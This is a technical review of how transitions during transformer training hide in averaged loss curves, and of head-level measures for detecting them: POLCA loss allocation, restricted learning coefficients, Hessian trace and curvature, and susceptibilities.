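A real transfer is unlikely to be perfectly balanced. One head's contribution may shrink before the other's has grown enough to replace it, and the loss on the phrase will rise for a time. This rise may be too small to see in the mean loss. If "ago" in such phrases makes up one token in 10,000 and the model loses the whole advantage in the example, the loss on those tokens rises by 0.64 nats and the mean loss by about 0.00006.

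### Choosing the data

In both cases, the researchers had a reason to choose the data before they saw the curves. They knew that code is repetitive and that induction heads continue repetitions. They also suspected that cooperation between the layers would displace simpler abilities, which they could use a one-layer model to isolate. Someone without these ideas might have measured every head on Wikipedia text and French and concluded that nothing further had changed.

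Head 0:0, which temporarily attended to spaces during training, shows how hard it can be to guess which data to test on. Few people would think to build a data set for this behaviour, and it is not obvious what it should contain. The researchers noticed the behaviour by looking at the head's attention.

Trying many data sets is possible but takes a lot of computation. With the earlier settings, measuring all 16 heads on all thirteen text collections would take 166,400 sampling steps for a single checkpoint, more than three times the length of the training run. Wang and colleagues estimate that the computation for a full set of curves grows in proportion to the number of heads and to the logarithm of the number of training steps. It also grows in proportion to the number of data sets, and a reference model has to be trained first.

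Such a search would produce 208 curves, and some would probably have odd bends from noise alone. A turning point found this way needs a separate check, such as the ablations used for the induction heads, before it counts as a change in the model.

Even a well-chosen data set contains more than one pattern. Code has repeated names, but also nested brackets, indentation and comments in ordinary English, and any of these could cause a head's coefficient to rise. Connecting head 1:6 with punctuation and special characters required reading individual passages. Grouping examples automatically by how their losses change reduces the guesswork, but someone still has to work out what the examples in each group have in common.

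## How averaging the loss hides separate transitions

A sharp improvement can be invisible in the mean loss because it affects few tokens, or because other improvements happen just before and after it. Measuring the loss on only the affected tokens solves the first problem but not always the second, since several improvements can affect the same token.

### Improvements on a few tokens

If a model learns a skill that lowers the loss by 1 nat on 0.5 per cent of tokens, the mean loss falls by 0.005 nats. In stage LM3 of the two-layer language model, the mean loss fell by 0.18 nats over 2,000 steps, an average of 0.005 nats every 56 steps. Learning the skill over 200 steps would make the loss curve 28 per cent steeper during those steps, and learning it over 500 steps would make the curve 11 per cent steeper. Noise between checkpoints can easily hide a change of that size.

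The mean also depends mostly on tokens that the model predicts badly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) recorded the loss of the Pythia models on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits (3.5 to 7 nats). A skill that turns a fairly good prediction into a nearly certain one therefore reduces a part of the mean that was already small.

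### Many drops at different times

It would take 36 skills of this size to produce the whole fall in LM3. If the model started to learn a new one every 56 steps and each took 200 steps, three or four would always be under way. The mean would then fall in nearly a straight line, although every skill had its own sharp drop. (Nobody has shown that LM3 consists of such skills.)

Michaud and colleagues produced this effect with an artificial task. Each input contains 100 random bits and a marker that selects one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. The frequency of the k-th subtask is proportional to k^(−1.4), so the most common subtask makes up about 35 per cent of the data and the hundredth about 0.05 per cent. On each subtask, the loss stays level, drops and levels off again. The drops come at different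 times, and the mean loss over all subtasks declines smoothly.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the mean loss in such a model as the sum of the frequencies of all skills not yet learned. If these frequencies are proportional to k^(−(α+1)), the sum left after n skills is roughly proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues suggest that the time needed to learn a skill may be inversely proportional to its frequency. The number of skills learned after S steps then grows as S^(1/(α+1)), and the loss that remains to be removed falls as

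S^(−α/(α+1))

This is a smooth power law, even though each term in the sum disappears abruptly.

The smoothness of the mean loss curve depends on how much the drops for individual skills overlap. In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), the wait before the k-th skill emerges and the time it then takes to develop are both proportional to k^(α+1). On a logarithmic time axis, all the drops are therefore equally wide, but the gaps between them shrink. For example, if α is 0.4 and each skill starts at a millionth of its final strength, the elapsed time grows by a factor of 1.38 while a skill goes from 10 to 90 per cent of that strength. The second skill takes 2.6 times as long to emerge as the first, which leaves a clear pause between them. The fifth takes only 1.37 times as long as the fourth, so it starts before the fourth has finished, and all later skills overlap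 too. The mean loss curve therefore shows a few early steps and then becomes smooth.

These calculations treat the skills as independent, but they may depend on each other in a network whose parts share one loss. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result without assuming independence from the start. They studied a two-layer network that learns a sum of many functions, each depending on one direction of the input. If the p-th function has strength 1/p, the network learns it abruptly at a time roughly proportional to p, and the total error falls roughly as one over the training time. The proof requires random Gaussian inputs and perpendicular directions, so it shows that gradient descent can produce a smooth error curve from sharp transitions, but not that transformers do so on text.

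In real text, even the loss on a single token can combine improvements that happen at different times. Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes and found some tokens whose loss drops at one particular size. They call these tokens monogenic, after traits that depend on a single gene. On most tokens, the loss improves at several sizes. They call these tokens polygenic and interpret the pattern as several skills contributing to one prediction. They compared finished models, but the same problem can arise between checkpoints during training. If three skills each improve the prediction of a token at a different time, the loss curve for that token alone is still gradual.

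Some changes do not affect the loss when they occur. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) reports that models form intermediate computations before the task loss decreases, and that ablating individual ones damages later performance. The early composition between heads in the two-layer language model also appears before it lowers the loss. Dilution and staggering do not explain these cases, because there is not yet any improvement to hide.

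### Dividing the loss by example and direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra track each token's loss separately and divide its changes among different directions in which the weights move. They call this method projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA). A polygenic token can then have several sharp drops in loss, each in its own direction.

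It extends loss change allocation, which Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed for single weights in *LCA*. When a weight moves a little, the mean loss changes by about the slope of the loss along that weight times the distance moved. These products add up to approximately the total change in loss, so each one is its weight's share of that change, in nats. A negative share means that the weight's movement lowered the loss.

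POLCA uses directions that combine many weights. The first is the top eigenvector of the Hessian of the mean loss at a checkpoint, which is the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. At each later checkpoint, POLCA removes the directions already chosen and finds the top eigenvector of what remains. This gives one direction per checkpoint, all perpendicular to each other.

For a token x, a direction b of length one and two successive checkpoints, the allocated change is

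(g·b)(s·b) + ½ κ (s·b)²

where g is the gradient of the token's loss at the earlier checkpoint, s is the change in the weights and κ is the curvature of the token's loss along b. The term (g·b)(s·b) is the first-order part, slope times distance. The other term corrects for the change in slope along the way. For example, with a slope of −0.2, a distance of 0.5 and a curvature of 0.4, the first-order part is −0.1 and the correction is +0.05, so the direction receives a change of −0.05 nats.

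Computing κ for every token would take too much compute, so the researchers estimate it by multiplying the curvature of the mean loss along b by the ratio of the change in the token's slope to the change in the mean slope. If their approximations held exactly, the whole expression would equal the distance moved times the average of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints. The derivation assumes that b is also an eigenvector of the token's own Hessian, which the researchers say is unlikely, but the correction matters little for the results.

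For each token and direction, the researchers add up the allocated changes from the start of training to get a curve called the projected loss. They discard directions along which the mean projected loss rises over training, and for each remaining direction they drop the tokens whose projected loss rises. They then group tokens with similar curves using HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and leaves outliers unassigned. They cluster each direction separately, so one token can belong to several groups.

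To date a breakthrough in a curve f, they look for the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + h) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − h)]

which compares the change over the next h steps with the change over the previous h. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date for its tokens falls after the mean loss has become flat.

This definition can count a small wobble as a breakthrough, because the expression has a largest value on every curve and the rule sets no minimum for it. The formula is also meant to find the start of a breakthrough, but on a falling curve it finds the end. Suppose h is 100 and the loss is 3 at steps 850 and 950, then 1 at steps 1,050 and 1,150. The expression is −2 at step 950 and +2 at step 1,050, so the rule picks step 1,050, when the drop is over. If the mean loss becomes flat at step 1,000, this drop counts as hidden even though it began before then.

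The definition also leaves out some cases of dilution. A skill that the model learns while the mean loss is still falling, as in LM3, would not count as hidden, however small its effect on the mean.

### Carrying in three-digit addition

The researchers first tried POLCA on a task where they knew the skills in advance. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9.5 million weights and four heads per layer to add two three-digit numbers. Over 10,000 training steps, they added one new direction every 200 steps, for a total of 50. They followed 5,000 output digits from 1,250 test problems.

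Each output digit has a position, from thousands to ones, and may require a carry. In 907 + 526 = 1433, the ones column gives 13, so the tens digit needs a carry. The tens column gives 3, so the hundreds digit does not. The hundreds column gives 14, which carries into the thousands.

Clustering the plain loss curves largely separated digit positions, which the model learns at different speeds. It did not separate digits that need a carry from those that do not, but POLCA did. The first direction POLCA found had a cluster of thousands digits, and the second had a cluster in which 90 per cent of the digits needed a carry.

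To compare the methods more fully, the researchers looked for the cluster with the highest share of carries under each one. They excluded clusters whose carries were mainly into the thousands place, where the model only has to choose between 0 and 1. They also counted the clusters with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the mean loss flattens.

| What they clustered | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
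|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Change in plain loss | 52.4% | 0% |
| Allocation to 50 single weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Squared slope along Hessian directions | 66.4% | 28.4% |
| POLCA, first-order part only | 94.8% | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |

With random digits, about 47 per cent of tens and hundreds digits need a carry, so the clusters from plain loss are hardly better than chance. POLCA has more opportunities to find a good cluster, because it searches up to 50 directions and the table gives only the best result. But each cluster has at least 150 tokens, and luck would almost never raise the share from 47 to 97 per cent in a group that size. The carrying cluster is therefore real, though it contains only 74 per cent of the relevant digits, not counting the outliers.

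Two skills with the same plain loss curve can still be separated by direction. Suppose that movement along one direction lowers the loss by 1 nat on digits with a carry, while simultaneous movement along another lowers it by 1 nat on digits without a carry. The plain curves for the two kinds of digit are identical, but each direction affects only one kind.

The result with random directions complicates the researchers' explanation. Finding the carrying cluster hardly depends on the Hessian, since random directions reach 90 per cent, but hidden breakthroughs nearly vanish without it. These are therefore separate findings, and a cluster can match a known skill without having a late breakthrough. The low figure for hidden breakthroughs with random directions also suggests that the loose definition does not simply turn any noise into a breakthrough, because 90 per cent of the dates would fall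 after step 1,000 if they were spread evenly over the run.

The comparison with single weights is not very informative because the researchers chose only the 50 weights that were largest at the end of training, out of more than 9 million. Adding up the allocations within each head would have better tested whether the skills are visible in the model's own components.

### Grammatical patterns in Wikipedia text

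For ordinary language, the researchers trained a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps, or about 115 million tokens. They followed 12,600 test tokens at intervals of 200 steps and used 30 directions. (They give the spacing between directions as 750 steps, which would yield only 18 or 19 in a run of this length, so one of the numbers is probably wrong.)

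The researchers excluded four directions because the mean projected loss rose along them. For the same reason, they excluded an average of more than half the tokens from each remaining direction. They labelled the clusters by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered 70 per cent of the cluster. Of the 26 remaining directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. The researchers then refined the labels by reading the ten examples closest to the centre of each cluster.

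Some clusters contain the word "of", repeated line breaks, or commas after parenthetical phrases. In one direction, the projected loss falls for appositives (noun phrases that rename the noun before them) and rises for similar phrases that are not appositives, such as items in a list. The falls are generally larger than the rises. When the loss falls for some tokens and rises for others, the mean shows only the net change. Rises and falls in the heads' learning coefficients can offset each other in a similar way.

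In the published plots, the curves for some directions bend sharply while the plain loss on the same tokens stays smooth. Clustering the plain loss gave only two groups, one of padding and one of nouns that span several tokens, with breakthroughs only very early in training.

The changes are small. In the plot for the appositives, the projected-loss axis is marked from 0 to −0.1 nats, while the plain-loss axis is marked up to 10. If the loss on 300 of the 12,600 tokens falls by 0.1 nats, the mean loss falls by about 0.002 nats.

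The evidence is weaker here than in the arithmetic experiment. The researchers do not report what fraction of the English clusters have hidden breakthroughs, so the claim rests on the shape of selected curves. They also have no list of true skills to compare with the clusters, and their labels are imprecise. For instance, they describe one cluster as predicting "to" and "from" in the text but "from" and "the" in the figure.

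### How much depends on the directions

The same change in loss can be divided differently depending on the directions chosen. Suppose the loss has slopes of −3 and +1 along two weights, and both weights increase by 1. To first order, the first weight lowers the loss by 3 nats and the second raises it by 1. The same movement can also be described using two other directions, one in which both weights increase equally and one in which the first increases as the second decreases. All the movement is along the equal-increase direction, so that direction accounts for the entire fall of 2 nats. Both descriptions are correct, but only the one based on individual weights shows two opposing contributions. Similarly, a sharp drop along one direction can become two gentler drops in another set of directions.

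The sizes of the drops are also uncertain, probably more so than their timing. Lan and colleagues found that the first-order calculation overestimated the total fall in loss by between 75 and 4,250 per cent in nine training setups, even when they applied it at every step. Using extra gradients between steps reduced the error to below 0.3 per cent. POLCA has a second-order correction, but in the English experiment it has to cover 200 steps at once. In the arithmetic plots, the axis for the projected loss along one direction is marked down to −4 nats, while the axis for the plain loss of the same tokens is marked only up to 2. A token's loss cannot fall below zero, so either other directions raised the loss on these tokens or the calculation exaggerates the fall.

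Another problem is that most learning may happen outside the directions of high curvature. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) reports that the loss stopped falling when training continued only along the most sharply curved directions. When those directions were removed from the updates instead, the loss fell as in ordinary training. The weights can bounce back and forth along sharp directions while making slow progress along flatter ones. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* likewise uses the sharp directions to explain how curvature changes, and does not treat them as the main place where the loss decreases.

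Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the very top directions probably reflect such bouncing. Removing directions along which the loss rises should help, and a direction that was steep at one checkpoint may carry useful progress at another. But this filter relies on the same approximate allocation it is meant to clean up. A head that changes slowly along a shallow direction could still be missing from the results.

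Choosing directions from the mean loss also dilutes the effects of rare skills, as the estimates for single heads do. A steep effect on rare tokens can count for no more than a shallow effect on all tokens, so the direction of a rare skill may rank too low to be selected. The English experiment also required at least 300 tokens per cluster. A skill used on 0.5 per cent of the 12,600 tokens would affect only 63, too few to form a cluster even if the loss on them dropped all at once. Finding it would take a larger test set or a lower minimum cluster size.

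### From a cluster to a head

Tokens that improve together along one direction may not all depend on the same mechanism. Two unrelated skills may develop at the same time, and one skill may spread over several directions. For example, repeated line breaks form a cluster in at least two of the English directions. For carrying, the known structure of addition provides an independent check on what the tokens have in common, but it does not show how the network computes a carry.

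None of the published results links a hidden breakthrough to a specific head. The researchers say that dividing the loss by direction can show where in the weights a breakthrough occurs, but they do not report using it to do so. Each direction can include weights from every head, every MLP layer and the embeddings.

The arithmetic model would be a good place to look for the connection because it has only 12 heads. The squared entries of a direction sum to 1 over all the weights, so the sum over one head's weights is that head's share of the direction. If dimensions are divided evenly among the heads, each head holds about 3 per cent of this model's weights. A head with 40 per cent of the carrying direction would therefore be an obvious candidate. Researchers could ablate it before and after the breakthrough and check whether the damage to digits with a carry increases more than the damage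 to other digits.

Researchers could also sum Lan and colleagues' allocation over each head's weights to give each head its own loss curve. Lan and colleagues did this for whole layers of image classifiers and found that the layers often made their largest gains on the same training step. In a three-layer network for recognizing handwritten digits, all three layers peaked together 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when they randomly shifted the layers' curves by up to two steps. They note that transformers might behave differently. If heads are also synchronized, the timing of a drop will not be enough to identify the responsible head, and researchers will need the ablation to do so.

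## Whole-model curvature and the curvature of single heads

Curvature is a more common measure than the learning coefficient of how the loss behaves around a checkpoint, and it is easier to divide among heads. Wang et al. and Hoogland et al. both computed it for the models whose learning coefficients they had tracked. Only some of the turning points in curvature occur near turning points in the learning coefficient.

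### How one head enters the total

If we list the weights head by head, the Hessian divides into blocks. The diagonal blocks contain the second derivatives for pairs of weights in the same head, and the off-diagonal blocks contain those for pairs in different heads.

The trace uses only the diagonal entries, each of which belongs to a single component. The whole-model trace is therefore exactly the sum of the traces of the heads, the embeddings and the remaining parts, even when the heads interact strongly. If a head accounts for 3 per cent of the trace and its trace doubles, the total rises by 3 per cent.

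Some of the terms can be negative, because most checkpoints are not at a minimum. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the example x² − y², whose trace is zero although the surface curves up along x and down along y. The total can therefore be near zero even when one head has a large positive trace and another has a large negative one.

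The largest eigenvalue is the highest curvature in any direction, so it does not add up in this way. A direction within one head is also a direction in the whole model, so the whole-model value is at least as large as any head's. Suppose one head has a largest eigenvalue of 100 and another, which does not interact with it, has 10. The second could rise to 90 without changing the whole-model value.

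If two heads do interact, the whole-model value can be larger than either head's own. In the earlier two-head example with loss (1 − uv)², the curvatures change as follows when both strengths grow together from 0 to 1:

| u and v | Loss | Trace of each head | Whole-model trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.98 | 1.96 | 1.02 |
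| 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The trace rises throughout, while the largest eigenvalue first falls and then rises. At the start, neither head has any curvature of its own, so all the curvature comes from the mixed derivative, which the trace leaves out.

*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) analyzes a simplified attention model with the same feature. The model has to find the one relevant token in a sequence and apply a linear map to it. Under some assumptions, its training depends on only two numbers, the strength of its attention to that token and the size of the map. The initial curvature again comes almost entirely from the mixed derivative. In simulations, the loss is sharpest around when the model learns to attend to the token, and a whole-model measure works well here because nothing else is changing.

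The curvature along the attention strength starts at zero and returns towards zero once nearly all the attention is on one token, because the function that converts scores into attention weights levels off. Low curvature in a head's attention weights could therefore mean either that the head has not begun to pick out a token or that it has finished learning to do so.

### Estimating the trace

The Hessian of the two-layer language model has about 11 trillion entries, far too many to compute. Wang and colleagues used the Hutchinson estimator, which needs only products of the Hessian with a vector. Each product costs a small multiple of a training step. If v is a vector whose entries are +1 or −1 at random, then

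vᵀHv = Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

The first sum is the trace, since vᵢ² is always 1, and the second averages to zero. The researchers averaged over 50 such vectors and computed the loss on 100 text samples. They found that these two numbers affected little except the amount of noise, whereas estimating the learning coefficient needs careful tuning. For a single head, they treated the loss as a function of that head's weights alone.

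The second sum causes part of the noise. With m vectors, its standard error is √(2/m), or 0.2 for 50 vectors, times the square root of the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. If the whole trace came from ten equally steep directions, each involving many weights, the error would be about 6 per cent of the trace; with a hundred, it would be 2 per cent. A head that doubles its 3 per cent share could therefore go unnoticed in the whole-model trace, although the change would be clear in the head's own trace.

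### Results for the language model

The whole-model trace shows the stage boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps but not the one at 6,500. After step 17,000 the learning coefficient largely levels off, while the trace keeps rising. Wang and colleagues report that changes in the restricted learning coefficients accompany changes in the trace during LM1, LM2 and LM5. The relationship is less reliable in LM3 and LM4, when the induction circuit forms.

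The late disagreement could arise because a direction's contribution to the trace grows in proportion to its steepness, while its contribution to the estimated learning coefficient levels off. If a single weight u adds cu² to the loss and c rises from 100 to 200, the trace rises by 200, but the estimated coefficient rises only from 0.489 to 0.494 at the settings used for the whole language model. The largest eigenvalue in this model reached about 5,000 during training, so a few steep directions could add a great deal to the trace and almost nothing to the coefficient.

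The traces of single heads partly distinguish the head types. In the first layer, the traces of the two previous-token heads plateau in the middle of training until the heads' composition scores with the induction heads peak. The traces of the multigram heads all peak around the end of LM2 or LM3. The trace of the current-token head, 0:5, stands out for its size, and its plateau ends at about the time the head's composition scores spike.

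The second layer is less clear. Induction head 1:7 peaks later than the others, but the curve for induction head 1:6 could be mistaken for a multigram head's. The 1:6 curve also has two peaks, and the researchers could not tell whether the second was a separate change, the end of a plateau that began at the first, or noise. They considered using the ends of plateaus as turning points, since that seemed to work for several first-layer heads, but 1:6 shows that this rule would be ambiguous.

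On code, the traces are much noisier and show few of the stage boundaries. The researchers call these results inconclusive, partly because some earlier runs with less compute gave smoother curves. The traces therefore neither support nor contradict the finding that the learning coefficients of the two induction heads peak at different times on code.

### Fisher information and Hessian rank

Wang and colleagues tried two other measures on the whole model. One was the trace of the Fisher information matrix, which equals the Hessian the loss would have if the model's own predictions were the true distribution of text. To estimate the trace, they generated text from the model at each checkpoint and applied the Hutchinson estimator to it, with 30 samples and five random vectors.

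The resulting curve has much the same shape as the Hessian trace but is noisier. The researchers attribute the extra noise to drawing new text at every checkpoint. Using five vectors instead of 50 would also make the error from the choice of vectors about three times as large. The Fisher matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so positive and negative curvature cannot cancel in its trace. Since the two curves have similar shapes, cancellation probably does not explain the overall shape of the Hessian trace.

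The other measure is the Hessian's rank, the number of directions with non-zero curvature. It has a closer theoretical connection to the learning coefficient, which is always at least half the rank. For w₁² + w₂⁴, the rank at the origin is 1 and the coefficient is 3/4. But Hoogland and colleagues point out that the rank is the same whether a direction is quartic or completely flat. The trace and the largest eigenvalue have the same limitation.

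Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so a threshold is needed for treating small ones as zero. Wang and colleagues tried a fixed threshold of 500 and an adaptive one of 7 per cent of the largest eigenvalue at each checkpoint. The fixed threshold gave a curve somewhat like the trace, but it barely changed early in training. The adaptive threshold gave a curve they could not interpret. Neither curve showed the stage boundaries found by other methods.

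A threshold of 500 also excludes directions that matter. A weight u that adds 100u² to the loss has an eigenvalue of 200, so it counts as flat, although its estimated learning coefficient is already close to the maximum of 1/2. The estimates used only three text samples and one random vector. The researchers regard the results as preliminary and suggest testing the method on a model small enough for an exact calculation.

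### Results for the regression model

Hoogland and colleagues computed the trace and largest eigenvalues of the regression model's Hessian on a batch of 1,024 samples. They refer to these measures collectively as curvature.

| Training steps | Learning coefficient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Early LR2, to about 20,000 | Rises | Rises |
| 20,000–40,000 | Rises | Falls |
| 40,000–120,000 | Falls | Falls |
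| From about 120,000 | Falls until 320,000 | Rises |

By their count, curvature reveals only one of the four stage boundaries, presumably the one at 126,000 steps, close to where the curvature starts to rise again. The curvature keeps falling through the boundary at 40,000 steps, although that boundary is easy to see even in the loss.

They explain the difference by noting that a few very steep directions dominate these measures, while the learning coefficient depends on many less steep ones. They also argue that the learning coefficient is easier to compute for large models, because the computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, whereas the computation needed for the full Hessian grows with the square of that number. This argument does not apply to the Hutchinson estimator, which never computes the full matrix.

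### Which measure gives the clearer picture

Wang and colleagues conclude that the learning coefficient gives a clearer picture of the language model's development than the trace does. But both research groups used the learning coefficient to define the stage boundaries. The comparison therefore counts it as a failure of curvature when only the learning coefficient turns at some step, but doesn't count a turn in curvature alone against the learning coefficient. A disagreement between the two measures doesn't by itself show which one is wrong.

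In the language model, the previous-token heads and the path of the model's outputs independently support the boundary at 6,500 steps. The trace shows nothing there, so it probably misses a real change.

The regression model is a less clear case. The curvature peaks at about 20,000 steps, which may reflect a real change that the standard stages leave out, in how much the model gains from later examples, at about step 23,000. The curvature has no turning point at 320,000 steps, where the learning coefficient has a trough, but it is hard to count this as a failure of the curvature because the path of the model's outputs shows nothing special there either.

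The comparison by head type is fairer because the types come from attention patterns and ablation. The learning coefficient does better here too, especially in the second layer. But Wang and colleagues judged the groups of trace curves by eye, and a stricter test would run the same clustering algorithm on both sets of curves.

The agreement between the trace and the learning coefficient estimate strengthens the case for the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 steps. The trace uses second derivatives at a single point, while the learning coefficient estimate uses gradients at many nearby points, so the two are unlikely to have the same errors.

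Cullen and colleagues use a different reference for comparison, the model's accuracy on examples held out from training. They trained a small two-layer network, not a transformer, to add numbers modulo 53. The network fits its training examples early but answers new ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the trace and the learning coefficient both peak before this improvement and then fall. After accuracy reaches its maximum, the learning coefficient keeps falling to a plateau, while the trace starts to rise.

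The researchers suggest that the network is still becoming simpler, while the loss becomes steeper along the directions that remain in use. For example, suppose two weights each add u² to the loss, then one stops affecting it and the other comes to add 4u². The trace rises from 4 to 8, while the learning coefficient falls from 1 to 1/2. In LR4, the regression model's learning coefficient also falls while its curvature rises, and many of its normalization weights shrink towards zero. The same explanation might apply, but nobody has measured which of that model's weights the loss becomes steeper along.

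In the grokking experiment, both measures follow the change in behaviour, but the later rise in the trace has no matching change in accuracy. A turning point in curvature can reflect a real change in the shape of the loss even if the model's answers stay the same.

### Block types in larger models

*The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) compares the curvature of different types of weights in GPT-2 and LLaMA models. It estimates curvature from squared gradients, using labels drawn from the model's own predictions, and averages it over all weights of each type. The embeddings have the lowest average curvature, followed by the query and key matrices, the MLP layers, the value and output matrices, and finally the normalization weights. This order appears within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and then persists. The researchers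 found no clear trend across layers.

*Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a single transformer block trained to recognize handwritten digits. The Hessian entries grow during training, but those for the value matrix remain the largest. The paper compares only the start and end of training, so it does not show when the entries grow.

If the order also holds within a single head, the value and output matrices contribute most of the head's trace, because its query, key, value and output matrices usually have the same number of weights. The trace would then respond more to changes in what the head writes than to changes in where it attends. A head that starts to attend to the previous token could change its function considerably without much effect on its total trace. Separate traces for the query–key and value–output weights would help distinguish the two kinds of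 change.

A stable order among block types is weak evidence about the curvature of single heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and if they all had equal curvature, doubling one head's curvature would raise the average by only 0.7 per cent.

### Effects of the learning rate

Changes in the optimizer's settings can also produce turning points in curvature. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, steps along the direction of highest curvature overshoot and grow if the Hessian's largest eigenvalue exceeds 2/η. Adam, the usual optimizer for transformers, divides each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Its limit is about 38/η at common settings and applies to the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian rescaled in the same way.

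In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) tracked this rescaled curvature in GPT-style models. Its largest eigenvalue falls while the learning rate rises during warm-up, stays near the limit while the rate is constant, and rises when the rate decays. For OLMo-2, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters, they used a measure that takes less compute, based on the smallest learning rate at which the next step would increase the loss. This measure falls early in training and then rises for the rest of the run, as expected from a learning rate that declines after warm-up.

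Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues (2026) found in *Taming Curvature* that surges in curvature also coincide with spikes in the loss and occur mostly during warm-up. They developed a way to track the largest rescaled eigenvalue at every training step in billion-parameter transformers. The steepest direction changes slowly, so they start each search from the previous step's direction and usually need fewer than five Hessian–vector products.

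The same method could help locate changes inside the model, because it provides the steepest direction as well as its curvature. As with the directions in POLCA, each head's share of the steepest direction would show which heads it mainly involves. If the steepest direction switched from one head to another, the shares would change even if the largest eigenvalue barely changed. However, the tracking is least reliable at such a switch, because its theoretical guarantee requires a clear gap between the two largest eigenvalues.

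Wang et al. and Hoogland et al. measured the ordinary Hessian, so the limit for Adam does not apply directly to their curves. Still, a turning point near the end of warm-up or the start of decay could come from the learning-rate schedule rather than from a new function in a head. One way to check is to repeat the run with the schedule change at a different step and see whether the turning point moves with it.

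## Other head-level measurements and larger models

Most of the evidence so far comes from learning coefficients in one small language model. Other researchers have tracked attention heads with different measurements, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Some, but not all, of the changes they found coincide with a change in the whole model's loss or accuracy. In a billion-parameter model, much of the change in a single head was part of a trend that nearly all components share.

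### Susceptibilities

Measuring a head on program code replaces the training text completely. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead consider a very small shift in the data. They mix a new distribution q′ into the training distribution q,

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

and measure how a component responds as h rises from zero. The response is the average rise in the training loss when a sampler perturbs the component's weights, which is also the basis of the weight-restricted learning coefficient. The rate at which this average changes is the component's susceptibility, χ. If v stands for the component's weights, v* for their values at the checkpoint, and nothing else varies, then

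χ = (1/nβ) · d/dh E_h[ℓ(v) − ℓ(v*)] at h = 0
  = −Cov[ℓ(v) − ℓ(v*), ℓ′(v) − ℓ(v)]

Here ℓ and ℓ′ are the mean losses on q and q′. Estimating the covariance in the second line requires only samples drawn with the original data, so the same samples can be reused for any number of small shifts. The new data can be a single token in its context, in which case ℓ′ is the loss on that token. Up to a constant factor, χ is roughly the rate at which a head's restricted learning coefficient changes as the data shift toward q′.

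The sign takes some care to interpret. Suppose that a component has one weight v, with a trained value of 0, and that moving it raises the mean loss by cv² and the loss on one kind of token by av². If the draws of v are Gaussian with variance s², then

χ = 2c(c − a)s⁴

In this example, χ is negative if the token depends on the weight more than the average token does. Baker and colleagues interpret a negative value as a sign that the head "expresses" the token, meaning that it helps to predict it, and a positive value as a sign that the head suppresses it. But χ is also positive here for a token that doesn't depend on the weight (a = 0), so a positive value doesn't necessarily mean that the head suppresses the token. They subtract each head's average over all tokens before further analysis, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity, because the average over the training distribution is already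 zero in the example.

In the same formula, c rises when a head becomes more important for other text, so the head's susceptibility to this token changes even while a stays the same.

Baker and colleagues computed susceptibilities for all 16 heads of the finished two-layer language model and used principal component analysis to find common patterns. In each layer, a pattern in which all the heads respond alike accounts for more than 95 per cent of the variance. The next pattern accounts for only 1.8 per cent in the first layer and 0.4 per cent in the second, but in all four training runs it separates the induction heads, the previous-token heads and the current-token head from the rest. For the two heads and two datasets they compared, a token's susceptibility barely correlates with the effect of ablating the head on that token, so the method gives largely separate evidence about head types.

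The shared pattern also dominates over time, accounting for 86 per cent of the variance when susceptibilities to whole datasets are analyzed at checkpoints throughout training.

### When structure forms in the two-layer model

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used susceptibilities to study when structure forms in the same 3-million-weight model. They sorted about 2 million tokens into patterns, such as induction, word endings and spacing, and plotted each head's average susceptibility to each pattern over training. They also mapped 260,000 tokens at four checkpoints with UMAP, which places tokens close together if the 16 heads respond to them similarly.

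| Change | Training step | Nearest whole-model boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptibilities to spacing tokens begin to fall | About 1,000 | 900 |
| Susceptibilities to induction patterns begin to rise slowly | About 2,000 | None nearby |
| The rise for induction patterns becomes rapid | Shortly before 10,000 | 8,500 |
| The group of spacing tokens changes shape again | Between 17,500 and 49,900 | None after 17,000 |

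The slow rise for induction patterns starts well inside LM2, and the composition scores between the induction heads and the previous-token heads also begin to climb at around step 2,000. The whole-model coefficient has no boundary inside LM2 that corresponds to this early start. The later, faster rise comes close to the boundary at the start of LM4.

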